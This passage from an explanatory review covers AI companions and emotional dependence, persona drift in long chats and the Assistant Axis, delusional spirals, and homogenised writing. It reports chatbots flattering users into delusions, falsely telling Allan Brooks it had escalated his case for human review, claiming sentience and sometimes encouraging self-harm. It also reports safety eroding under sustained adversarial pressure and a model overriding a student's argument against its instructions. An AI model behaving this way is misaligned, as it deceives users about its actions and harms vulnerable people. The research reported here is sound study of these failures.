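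The difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual spread of scores between people), with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. This rules out all but a very small average effect. Social health did not differ significantly either. People who talked about emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. So the trial found attachment, but not the harm that would make it dependence. A month may be too short for that harm to appear, and a few people could have been badly affected without changing the average much.

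Memory seems to matter less than the story about the landlord suggests. Kirk and colleagues found mostly no effect from giving the model access to earlier chats, although people clearly noticed when it had that access. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of past sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a survey, and the third's received neither. People's sense of closeness changed mainly with repeated use, whichever model they had. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it can't show what would have happened without one.

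Even a single conversation can influence people without doing them much good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British adults a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed its advice, against 59.5% of the control group. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. By then, symptoms of anxiety or depression had worsened in about 6% to 8% of people in every group. An automatic checker screened every message and found only 0.09% potentially harmful, so nearly all the responses would have passed review. The trial found no lasting harm, but one conversation is weak evidence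 about the effects of months of use.

The best test of whether a companion chatbot helps lonely people includes a group without a chatbot. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes such a trial, led by Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia, with nearly 300 first-semester students. For two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, and a third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The companion did no better or worse than the journal.

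Some chatbots may improve their users' wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several institutions, reports benefits from Flourish, an app built for this purpose using psychological research. When asked about their experience with the app, 58% of participants described improvements in their overall wellbeing. The trial does not establish whether such gains last, and its result may not apply to general assistants, which are not designed for this purpose.

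### Grief after an update

If people are attached to a chatbot, they should be upset when it changes. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. According to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), they classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change.

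The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become somebody else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and about 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

The companies chose when to release the updates, so the timing had nothing to do with any one user's life. This is fairly convincing evidence that the changes caused the distress. It doesn't show how common such attachment is, because people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are likely to be unusually devoted to it, and the researchers measured words rather than diagnoses. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient. He thinks the risk is that a company's decision can hurt people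 who are attached.

The ChatGPT update reportedly made the assistant less sycophantic, which a rater judging single responses should welcome. But it hurt people who were attached to the earlier model, so a company can cause distress by correcting an overly warm assistant.

### Does loneliness come first?

Chatbots do best in short experiments. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) reports that a short session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. That relief is real and may matter a lot to someone awake and miserable at three in the morning. The student trial suggests that the relief doesn't necessarily accumulate over two weeks.

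Longer studies are less favourable, but they are observational. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and loneliness also predicted heavier use later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing through less contact with people, which is the loop in the woman's story. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and the result held when they left out people who had stopped using chatbots. Still, a divorce or job loss could reduce someone's social contact and wellbeing and also lead them to use a chatbot.

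A survey taken at a single moment is even harder to interpret. If it found that companion users were lonelier than other people, this could be entirely because lonely people are more likely to use companions. Suppose 300 people out of 1,000 are lonely, and half of the lonely people use a companion but only a fifth of the others do. Then 150 of the 290 users are lonely, or 52%, compared with 150 of the 710 non-users, or 21%. The survey could show the same result if companions made people lonely.

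Loneliness isn't the only thing that draws people to chatbots. Phang and colleagues found more emotional content in voice chats than in text chats when people chose the mode themselves, but no clear increase when the researchers assigned voice at random. People who want an emotional conversation apparently choose voice. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had often run out of other options, so taking the chatbot away might leave some of them with nobody to talk to.

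### Attachment, habit or addiction

The word "dependence" also covers very different conditions. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of social robots and chatbots published or posted between 2010 and 2025. They judged the studies against strict psychological definitions, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to the figure they are attached to, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated from it. Addiction requires signs such as loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continuing despite harm.

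The reviewers concluded that the bonds in these studies could be meaningful, but that the studies established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. One of the 12 studies was a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% said they were lonely and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. Relying on something for comfort is not a disorder, and the reviewers are right that researchers have often used clinical terms loosely.

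Their conclusion covers only what those studies had shown, so it doesn't rule out that chatbots can be addictive. The 12 studies were not exhaustive, and the reviewers had lost the records of their original search. Other researchers think the addiction label fits some users. PsyPost's *researchers identify three distinct faces of ai chatbot addiction* describes an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments whose writers said that a chatbot dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to stop. Treuer and Incze (2026) argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* that intensive use can work like a behavioural addiction and may contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. The posts show that some people recognise symptoms of addiction in themselves but not how many do, and Treuer and Incze offer a viewpoint based on early clinical observations.

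A person can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without being addicted to it. The woman who turns down dinner with her colleague may be able to stop using the chatbot whenever she likes, but she would still be losing something. Severe cases are harder to study, because researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to hours of emotional conversation a day. Luettgau and colleagues limited their study to one short session partly for that reason. The Carnegie Mellon team that Lindahl describes is instead reading court documents from cases in which people allege that a chatbot harmed them. These records can show how a relationship developed over months, but only for people whose cases went to court.

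## Why do chatbots change character in long conversations?

Researchers who study emotional dependence try to keep the chatbot the same and look for changes in the person, but the chatbot can also change during a long conversation. This persona drift can happen because a language model bases each response on the conversation so far, including its own earlier responses, so a shift in one response can carry over into the next. How far the model drifts depends heavily on the subject and on how the user reacts. The length of the conversation alone explains less than one might expect.

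### Each response becomes part of the next prompt

A language model keeps no running memory of a conversation, so each time the user sends a message, the software gives the model the whole exchange as one long text, and the model writes a likely continuation. Post-training makes the assistant's usual manner likely, but the earlier text can make a different manner likely. By turn 50 of the ghost-story session, that text includes dozens of passages in the ghost's voice, all under the assistant's name, so another one is a natural continuation even if the user has only asked about the weather. The model itself has not changed, and a new session would normally begin in the assistant's usual manner.

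*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data and later asked for a different method. When the model could see its old response, it copied over a setting that didn't belong in the new code, which caused a bug. Without the old response, it wrote the code correctly. The researchers then reran real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, and replaced each past response with a one-sentence summary. The new responses were often as good as the originals or better, and typically about 25% shorter.

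Behaviour carries over too. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, built conversations out of questions from existing tests and recorded whether each answer showed a particular behaviour. These are some of their averages for three open-weight models:

| Behaviour | Chance of it if the previous answer showed it | Chance of it if the previous answer did not |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | 90% | 33% |
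| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | 11% |
| Getting a trivia question wrong | 44% | 32% |

If each answer depended only on its question, the two columns would match. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed largely similar patterns. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one question would probably refuse a close variant too. The carry-over weakened when they shuffled the questions, which is consistent with earlier answers influencing later ones, but also with similar questions getting similar answers.

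Carry-over also fades without reinforcement. The gap for refusals is 57 percentage points after one turn. If the same odds apply at every turn, the gap after $t$ turns is $0.57^t$, or about 6 points after five. A model that only tends to repeat itself will therefore return to its usual behaviour unless something sustains the drift. The user's next message can do that, for instance by replying to the ghost as if it were real.

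*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites research in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, perhaps because the opening instructions count for less as the text after them grows. Sycophancy may make this worse by drawing the model towards whatever the user seems to expect. The weaker influence of the opening instructions better explains changes in a character assigned there than changes in the default assistant, whose character comes from training.

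A model's stated opinions can also shift. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. When the researchers gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a belief, those choices shifted in the same direction as the stated beliefs.

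### Finding the assistant's character inside a model

To measure drift, researchers need a way to tell how far a model is from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a measure in the internal activity of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. This activity is the long list of numbers that a model computes as it writes each word.

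First they listed 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. They told each model to play each character while answering the same 240 questions, and another model judged whether it was really playing the part. For each character that it played fully, they averaged its internal activity over the answers to get $a_k$. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self, to get $a_{\text{default}}$. With $K$ characters, the Assistant Axis is the difference

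$$v = a_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k$$

This is a direction $v$, and the model's activity $h$ at any moment has a position along it, $\langle h, v\rangle$. This value is high when the model is close to its default assistant character and low when it is closer to the other characters.

The researchers checked the direction in several ways. A standard statistical method for finding the main way the characters differ produced a similar direction in all three models, with roles like evaluator at one end and figures like bards and ghosts at the other. Pushing a model's activity along this direction also changed its behaviour. Qwen, told to act as a debugger and asked its name, normally answered that it was Qwen. After a push away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and after a stronger push it talked about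 praying to the god of the code.

The team also tested the axis in versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained. Pushing these models towards the assistant end made them describe helpful human roles, such as therapists and consultants, more often. The assistant seems to be partly a blend of characters from the training text, and post-training seems to keep the model in that role only loosely.

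*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without assuming that a model has one true assistant direction. Its experiments suggest that models use partly the same internal features to switch from assistant to role-play as from assistant to storytelling. A session that begins as fiction may therefore start some distance from the assistant character.

### Why talk about feelings drifts and talk about code does not

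Lu and colleagues then measured each model's position throughout whole conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. For each subject they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 took turns playing the user.

The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed within the assistant's normal range, but they moved much further away in therapy and philosophy conversations. This held for all three models and all three simulated users.

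The researchers analysed 15,000 of the user messages to find out why. The model's position depended mostly on the message it had just received. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position during its next response, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and how-to advice kept it near the assistant. It moved away when users confided something painful, demanded a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience, as in "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

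One plausible reason is that almost any competent consultant could write the checklist, but nobody could answer the question about the air in a consultant's voice. This also complicates the idea that small shifts add up inside the model, because much of the build-up in these conversations may be in the user's messages, which become more intimate or insistent partly in response to the model's last reply.

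Drift matters because a model that has left its usual character is more likely to behave badly. In another test, the team opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then asked each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role mattered too, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

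### Limiting how far a model can move

If the position along the axis predicts trouble, a developer could stop it from falling too low. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping. While the model writes, a rule adjusts its activity at several stages of the computation:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 10. If the position is 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds three units of $v$ and raises the position to 10.

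They tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that use a role to provoke harmful answers. It cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had tried many settings and picked the one that did best on these same tests, so the benefit elsewhere may be smaller.

The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version recognised signs of serious distress. The user's messages stayed the same in every replay,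 so these cases can't show how a person would have responded to the capped model's replies.

Capping probably has some drawbacks that the tests did not cover. None of the four tests measured fiction writing, although requests for a literary voice were among those that moved the models furthest. A novelist who wants a convincing murderer might find a capped model dull. The floor is also close to the assistant's average position, so capping changes some ordinary responses. Only someone with access to a model's internal activity can apply capping, and the researchers had not tried it on the strongest commercial models.

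### Long coding sessions

Coding looked safe in these experiments, but the conversations were short. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions, mostly programming, that volunteers donated. In these sessions an AI agent reads files, edits code and runs tools, sometimes for hours. The longest had 2,484 user turns.

The researchers copied a session at a chosen point and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They then discarded the copy, so the question did not affect the original session. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept the assistant's usual reserve. The team also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length, and measured drift as the filler score minus the real-session score. In one case, the model said after the filler that it had no preference (a score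 of 3) but chose Python after the real session (a score of 0).

In the main comparison, 23 models from ten organisations received the same 1,242-turn session, and 17 of them drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly moved. When the team added newer models in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, GPT-6 drifted by almost nothing, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Newer models are therefore not reliably steadier. A Claude model wrote the original session, so some of the drift in other companies' models may come from imitating its style.

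Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way through, and then declined mildly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones produced about as much drift. Summarising the earlier part of a session, as agents often do when it gets too long, made almost no difference across 169 summaries. The size of the drift depended on which model scored it. The main scorer found an average of 0.165 points over all the sessions, but scorers from five model families disagreed about whether the average was even positive. They agreed about which of the tested models drifted more, so the ranking is better evidence than the amount.

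Inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens (words or parts of words) largely restored the assistant's manner. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed an example of a brief answer. Scores rose to near the maximum for almost every model, including those that had barely drifted. These scores are limited evidence of recovery, because a model that has just read that it has no preferences can easily give the expected answer about its favourite language. On a separate set of strict formatting tasks, a placebo exchange with the same structure worked just as well. The reminder seems to reset the model's general manner rather than specifically correct drift.

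Having a favourite programming language harms nobody, but the change caused some practical problems. In plain chat, several Claude models began to ignore an instruction to output only one command, and models from other companies sometimes wrote far longer answers. When the models kept using tools for the same task, the long history helped them because it contained the relevant files and errors. Ding and colleagues could not reproduce the behavioural scores by pushing a model along one internal direction. The drift they measured may be a different change from movement along the Assistant Axis, even though both are called drift.

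### When the other party keeps pushing

In the coding sessions, the user mostly wanted working code, and the drift levelled off. In other conversations, the drift continues. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two copies of the same model debated controversial topics for 20 turns. The debates began alike, but each model tested gradually settled into its own way of writing, whatever the topic. The researchers call these endpoints attractors, a mathematical term for states that a system tends to settle into.

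When different models debated each other, their influence was unequal. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 finding from Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to little more than symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. An enthusiastic human user might have a similar effect, but these experiments included no people.

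A hostile user can also keep changing how a chatbot behaves as a conversation goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models against a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful request. An automatic classifier judged 85% to 100% of first responses safe, depending on the model and request. That fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth response and 15% to 44% by the fifty-first. The study used only two requests and one classifier, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models or subjects. Still, the decline is large enough to make a test of first responses a poor guide to long conversations.

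### The Allan Brooks case

In May 2025, weeks after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, Allan Brooks was discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes him as a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. In a conversation that lasted 300 hours over about three weeks and ran to more than a million words, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful new formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. People now call this kind of episode a delusional spiral, in which a person's false beliefs and a chatbot's agreement strengthen each other.

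He broke free with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which had not written the weeks of encouraging replies. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course. That fits the mechanism, because the model is continuing a text that includes the absurd replies.

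Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that, at the end of the episode, Brooks realised what had happened and told ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation and later that it had marked it for human review, but it could do neither. The claims were so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether they were true. A rule against false claims about the product would cover each of those messages, but a rater would need to know what the product can do to apply it.

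Adler also ran automatic classifiers over ChatGPT's messages. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* reports that more than 85% of the messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. OpenAI had built these classifiers and published them as part of its research with MIT earlier that year.

The right check on single messages could therefore detect part of this harm, an important exception to the claim that per-response rules miss gradual harms. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

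The count still adds something that a single flag lacks, because hundreds of such messages to one person are more worrying than one each to hundreds of people. To judge how alarming 85% is, we would also need to know how often the classifier flags messages in ordinary conversations, since one that flags half of all friendly messages would be much less useful.

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff that the experience had severely affected him psychologically, and they replied with advice about changing the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks during long sessions. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and has since tested for this.

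### Chat logs from people who reported harm

One case can't show what is typical of these spirals. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The researchers defined 28 features, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and used a language model to check every message for them, with the three preceding messages as context. In a sample that the researchers also labelled by hand, the model agreed with them 77.9% of the time.

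More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2% they implied that they were sentient. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. Most of these features were visible with very little context, as in the Brooks case.

Some responses were clearly bad on their own. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after 56.4% of these messages, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts towards others, the chatbots discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. A rule that checks each response separately should catch failures like these.

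In the logs, after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a message expressing romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. These are correlations, so romance may prolong conversations or may be more common among people who were going to stay anyway. Dohnány et al. describe a similar loop, in which chatbots' tendencies and people's cognitive biases reinforce each other until a vulnerable person becomes more isolated and more certain of a false belief. They support this with computer simulations.

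Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users, so their figures can't be used to estimate how common such spirals are. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to delusions, large collections of ordinary chats don't fill that gap because they lack the long histories and relevant subjects. More cases are reaching the courts. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Michael Lines, who alleges that weeks of ChatGPT conversations drove him to attempt suicide.

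Conversation length is only part of the problem. Half of the 19 people's 4,761 conversations were no longer than 14 messages. Many participants worked hard to bring "their" chatbot back each time. One asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality and received one that included the words "She is mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". By pasting it into conversation after conversation, this user restored the text that causes drift, which starting a new session normally removes.

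## Do shared AI assistants make people write and think alike?

Long conversations can lead the same model to give different answers, but most people ask short, ordinary questions and may all get much the same answer. In experiments, people who let an assistant do much of their writing produced more similar work. It is less clear whether writing in general is becoming more uniform. People's opinions seem harder to shift, at least when a chatbot argues covertly.

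### How a good answer reduces variety

Suppose 1,000 teachers each choose a novel for a class of 12-year-olds, and their choices spread evenly over ten good books. Then they start asking an AI assistant, which always recommends the same excellent book from the ten. Seven hundred take its advice, and the rest spread about evenly over the other nine. Every class still has a good book, and some have a better one than before, but 700 classes are now reading the same novel, up from 100.

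The effective number of answers measures this change. If $p_i$ is the share of people who choose answer $i$, then

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

At first each book has a share of 0.1, so the squares add up to 0.1 and the effective number is 10. After the teachers start using the assistant, the favourite has a share of 0.7 and contributes 0.49, while the other nine together contribute 0.01, so the sum is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. All ten books are still in use, but there is only as much variety as if the teachers had split evenly between two. The sum of squares is also the chance that two teachers picked at random chose the same book, which has risen from 10% to 50%.

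This measure mostly reflects the popular answers. If the choices of the 300 independent teachers had been spread over 100 books instead of nine, the effective number would still be about 2. Some researchers use a version based on entropy, which gives rare answers more weight and would rise from 3.6 to 7.3 in the same case. Two studies can therefore report very different effective numbers for the same set of answers.

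### Why training narrows the range

Part of the narrowing comes from the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. As Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) point out in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, this teaches it to favour likely continuations. It therefore favours common phrases and viewpoints over rare ones, and its training text already overrepresents dominant languages and cultures.

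Training on preferences can narrow the range much more. As the debate example showed, it favours giving the top-scoring answer every time, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If answer $i$ originally had share $p_i$ and has score $r_i$, and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

$$p_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{p_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

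Training can turn a slight preference among raters into near-uniform answers. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives ten answers equally often, and one of them scores 0.3 points higher than the rest. Raters would choose that answer over any one of the others only 57% of the time. With a penalty strength of 0.1, training raises its share from 10% to 69%, and the effective number of answers falls from 10 to about 2. Halving the penalty strength raises the share to 98%.

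Even the slight preference may be an error. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended questions with many good answers. Leading preference models' scores correlated less closely with the average human rating when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Training an assistant on these scores could make it favour one answer over others that people like just as much.

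Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared eight families of open models before and after post-training. They asked each model for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics. They report that the narrowing from post-training affects which solutions the models represent, so researchers need to check which ideas disappeared as well as measure how much variety was lost. Some narrowing is deliberate, since post-training should remove abuse and falsehoods.

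### Do different assistants give the same answers?

If each company's assistant recommended a different novel, the teachers would keep some of their variety. Jiang and colleagues tested whether different models give different answers, using 100 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot. In their main comparison, 25 models answered each question 50 times. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

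In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about wealth and self-help, two versions of the Qwen model both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, also shared whole phrases when describing a phone case.

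These similarity scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. As a guide to the scale, Jiang and colleagues offer random pairs of answers to different questions, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. Those pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the sameness is real, but much of the high score comes from answering the same question in the same format.

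Jiang and colleagues reported that when models wrote a metaphor about time, the answers formed two main visual clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found rivers in 80.5% of them and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer images. Among the 617 answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used rivers, so the effective number of metaphors was at most 1.4. The critics are right that the answers did not form two clusters, but a set of answers dominated by one metaphor is hardly more varied.

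Neither team could compare the models with people. The river of time is an ancient image, so human writers might also choose it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

### What happens to people's writing

Two controlled studies suggest that much of the sameness in a model's answers survives even when people can rewrite them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that access to AI-generated ideas raised the quality of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another, so a judge who read one story at a time would see only the improvement. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays varied less from author to author when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions.

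How people use the assistant seems to matter a lot. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with the option of using GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of the second group used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those written alone. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster that contained none of the unaided essays.

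Heavy users were also 68.9% more likely than people writing alone to take a neutral position. However, the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not how heavily people used it, so people with no strong view about money may have chosen to rely on it more. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. A developer who asked only whether users liked their essays would find no problem.

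A second test in the same paper avoids that difficulty because the students and the AI models revised the same drafts. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, along with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions were small and moved the essays in different directions. Three AI models, given the same comments, made larger changes, most of which moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

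One student had concluded that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The researchers had told Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the student's reasoning by changing this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. A rater could catch that error by comparing the draft with the edit, but could see the common direction of the changes only across many essays. The students never saw these edits, and some would surely have rejected them.

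The evidence from published writing is more mixed. Kosch and colleagues analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied after AI writing tools appeared, and sentence rhythm did not become more uniform. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", spiked around 2024 and then faded. Papers did come to share more phrasing, but this began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and by 2026 the overlap had returned to its historical level.

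This is good evidence that AI does not make all writing more alike. But conference papers pass through several authors and reviewers, who may remove a model's stylistic patterns, and papers with a wide vocabulary can still make similar arguments. Sourati and colleagues describe research that found less variety of style over time on Reddit and in scientific writing. Different kinds of writing may be changing in different ways.

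### When writers and assistants influence each other

Experiments that last an hour can't show where years of shared use would lead. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, address that question with a mathematical model. Each author has a current style $p$ and a preferred style $r$, and the assistant has a style $q$. In every round the author moves part of the way towards a mixture of the last two:

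$$p_{\text{next}} = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda\,q\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is how quickly the author adapts, and $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, is the pressure to conform to the assistant. If the assistant stays fixed, the author's style eventually settles at the mixture in the square brackets. The difference between any two authors with the same $\lambda$ then shrinks to $(1-\lambda)$ times the difference between their preferred styles.

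Suppose one author prefers to write 30% of sentences in the first person, another prefers 10%, and the assistant starts at 5%. With a conformity of 0.5, the model predicts these results:

| Assistant | First author | Second author | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Fixed | 17.5% | 7.5% | 10 points |
| Updated equally from both authors' writing | 25% | 15% | 10 points |
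| Personal to each author, with two-thirds of each update from that author | 27.5% | 12.5% | 15 points |

Updating a shared assistant on its users' writing changes the styles authors end up with but does not restore the lost variety. A personal assistant restores some of it because it adapts to its own user. In the model, all authors end up with the same style if they follow a fixed assistant completely and give their own preferences no weight. In that case, if they moved a tenth of the way towards the assistant each round, the 20-point difference would shrink to about 2 points after 22 rounds.

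Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why authors would conform to an AI assistant's style. Polished, standard prose pleases reviewers, but the author gives up some individuality. That individuality also makes other authors easier to tell apart, a benefit each author has no reason to consider. Suppose sounding standard is worth 3 units, being distinguishable is worth 2, and abandoning one's own style is a loss of 1. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, each author moves halfway to the assistant's style, although the group would be better off if nobody moved.

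The model does not estimate how much real writers conform, and its simulations used invented values. It also leaves out colleagues, books and all other influences on how people write. Because it models only style, it does not predict that people will come to agree with each other.

### Do people's opinions follow?

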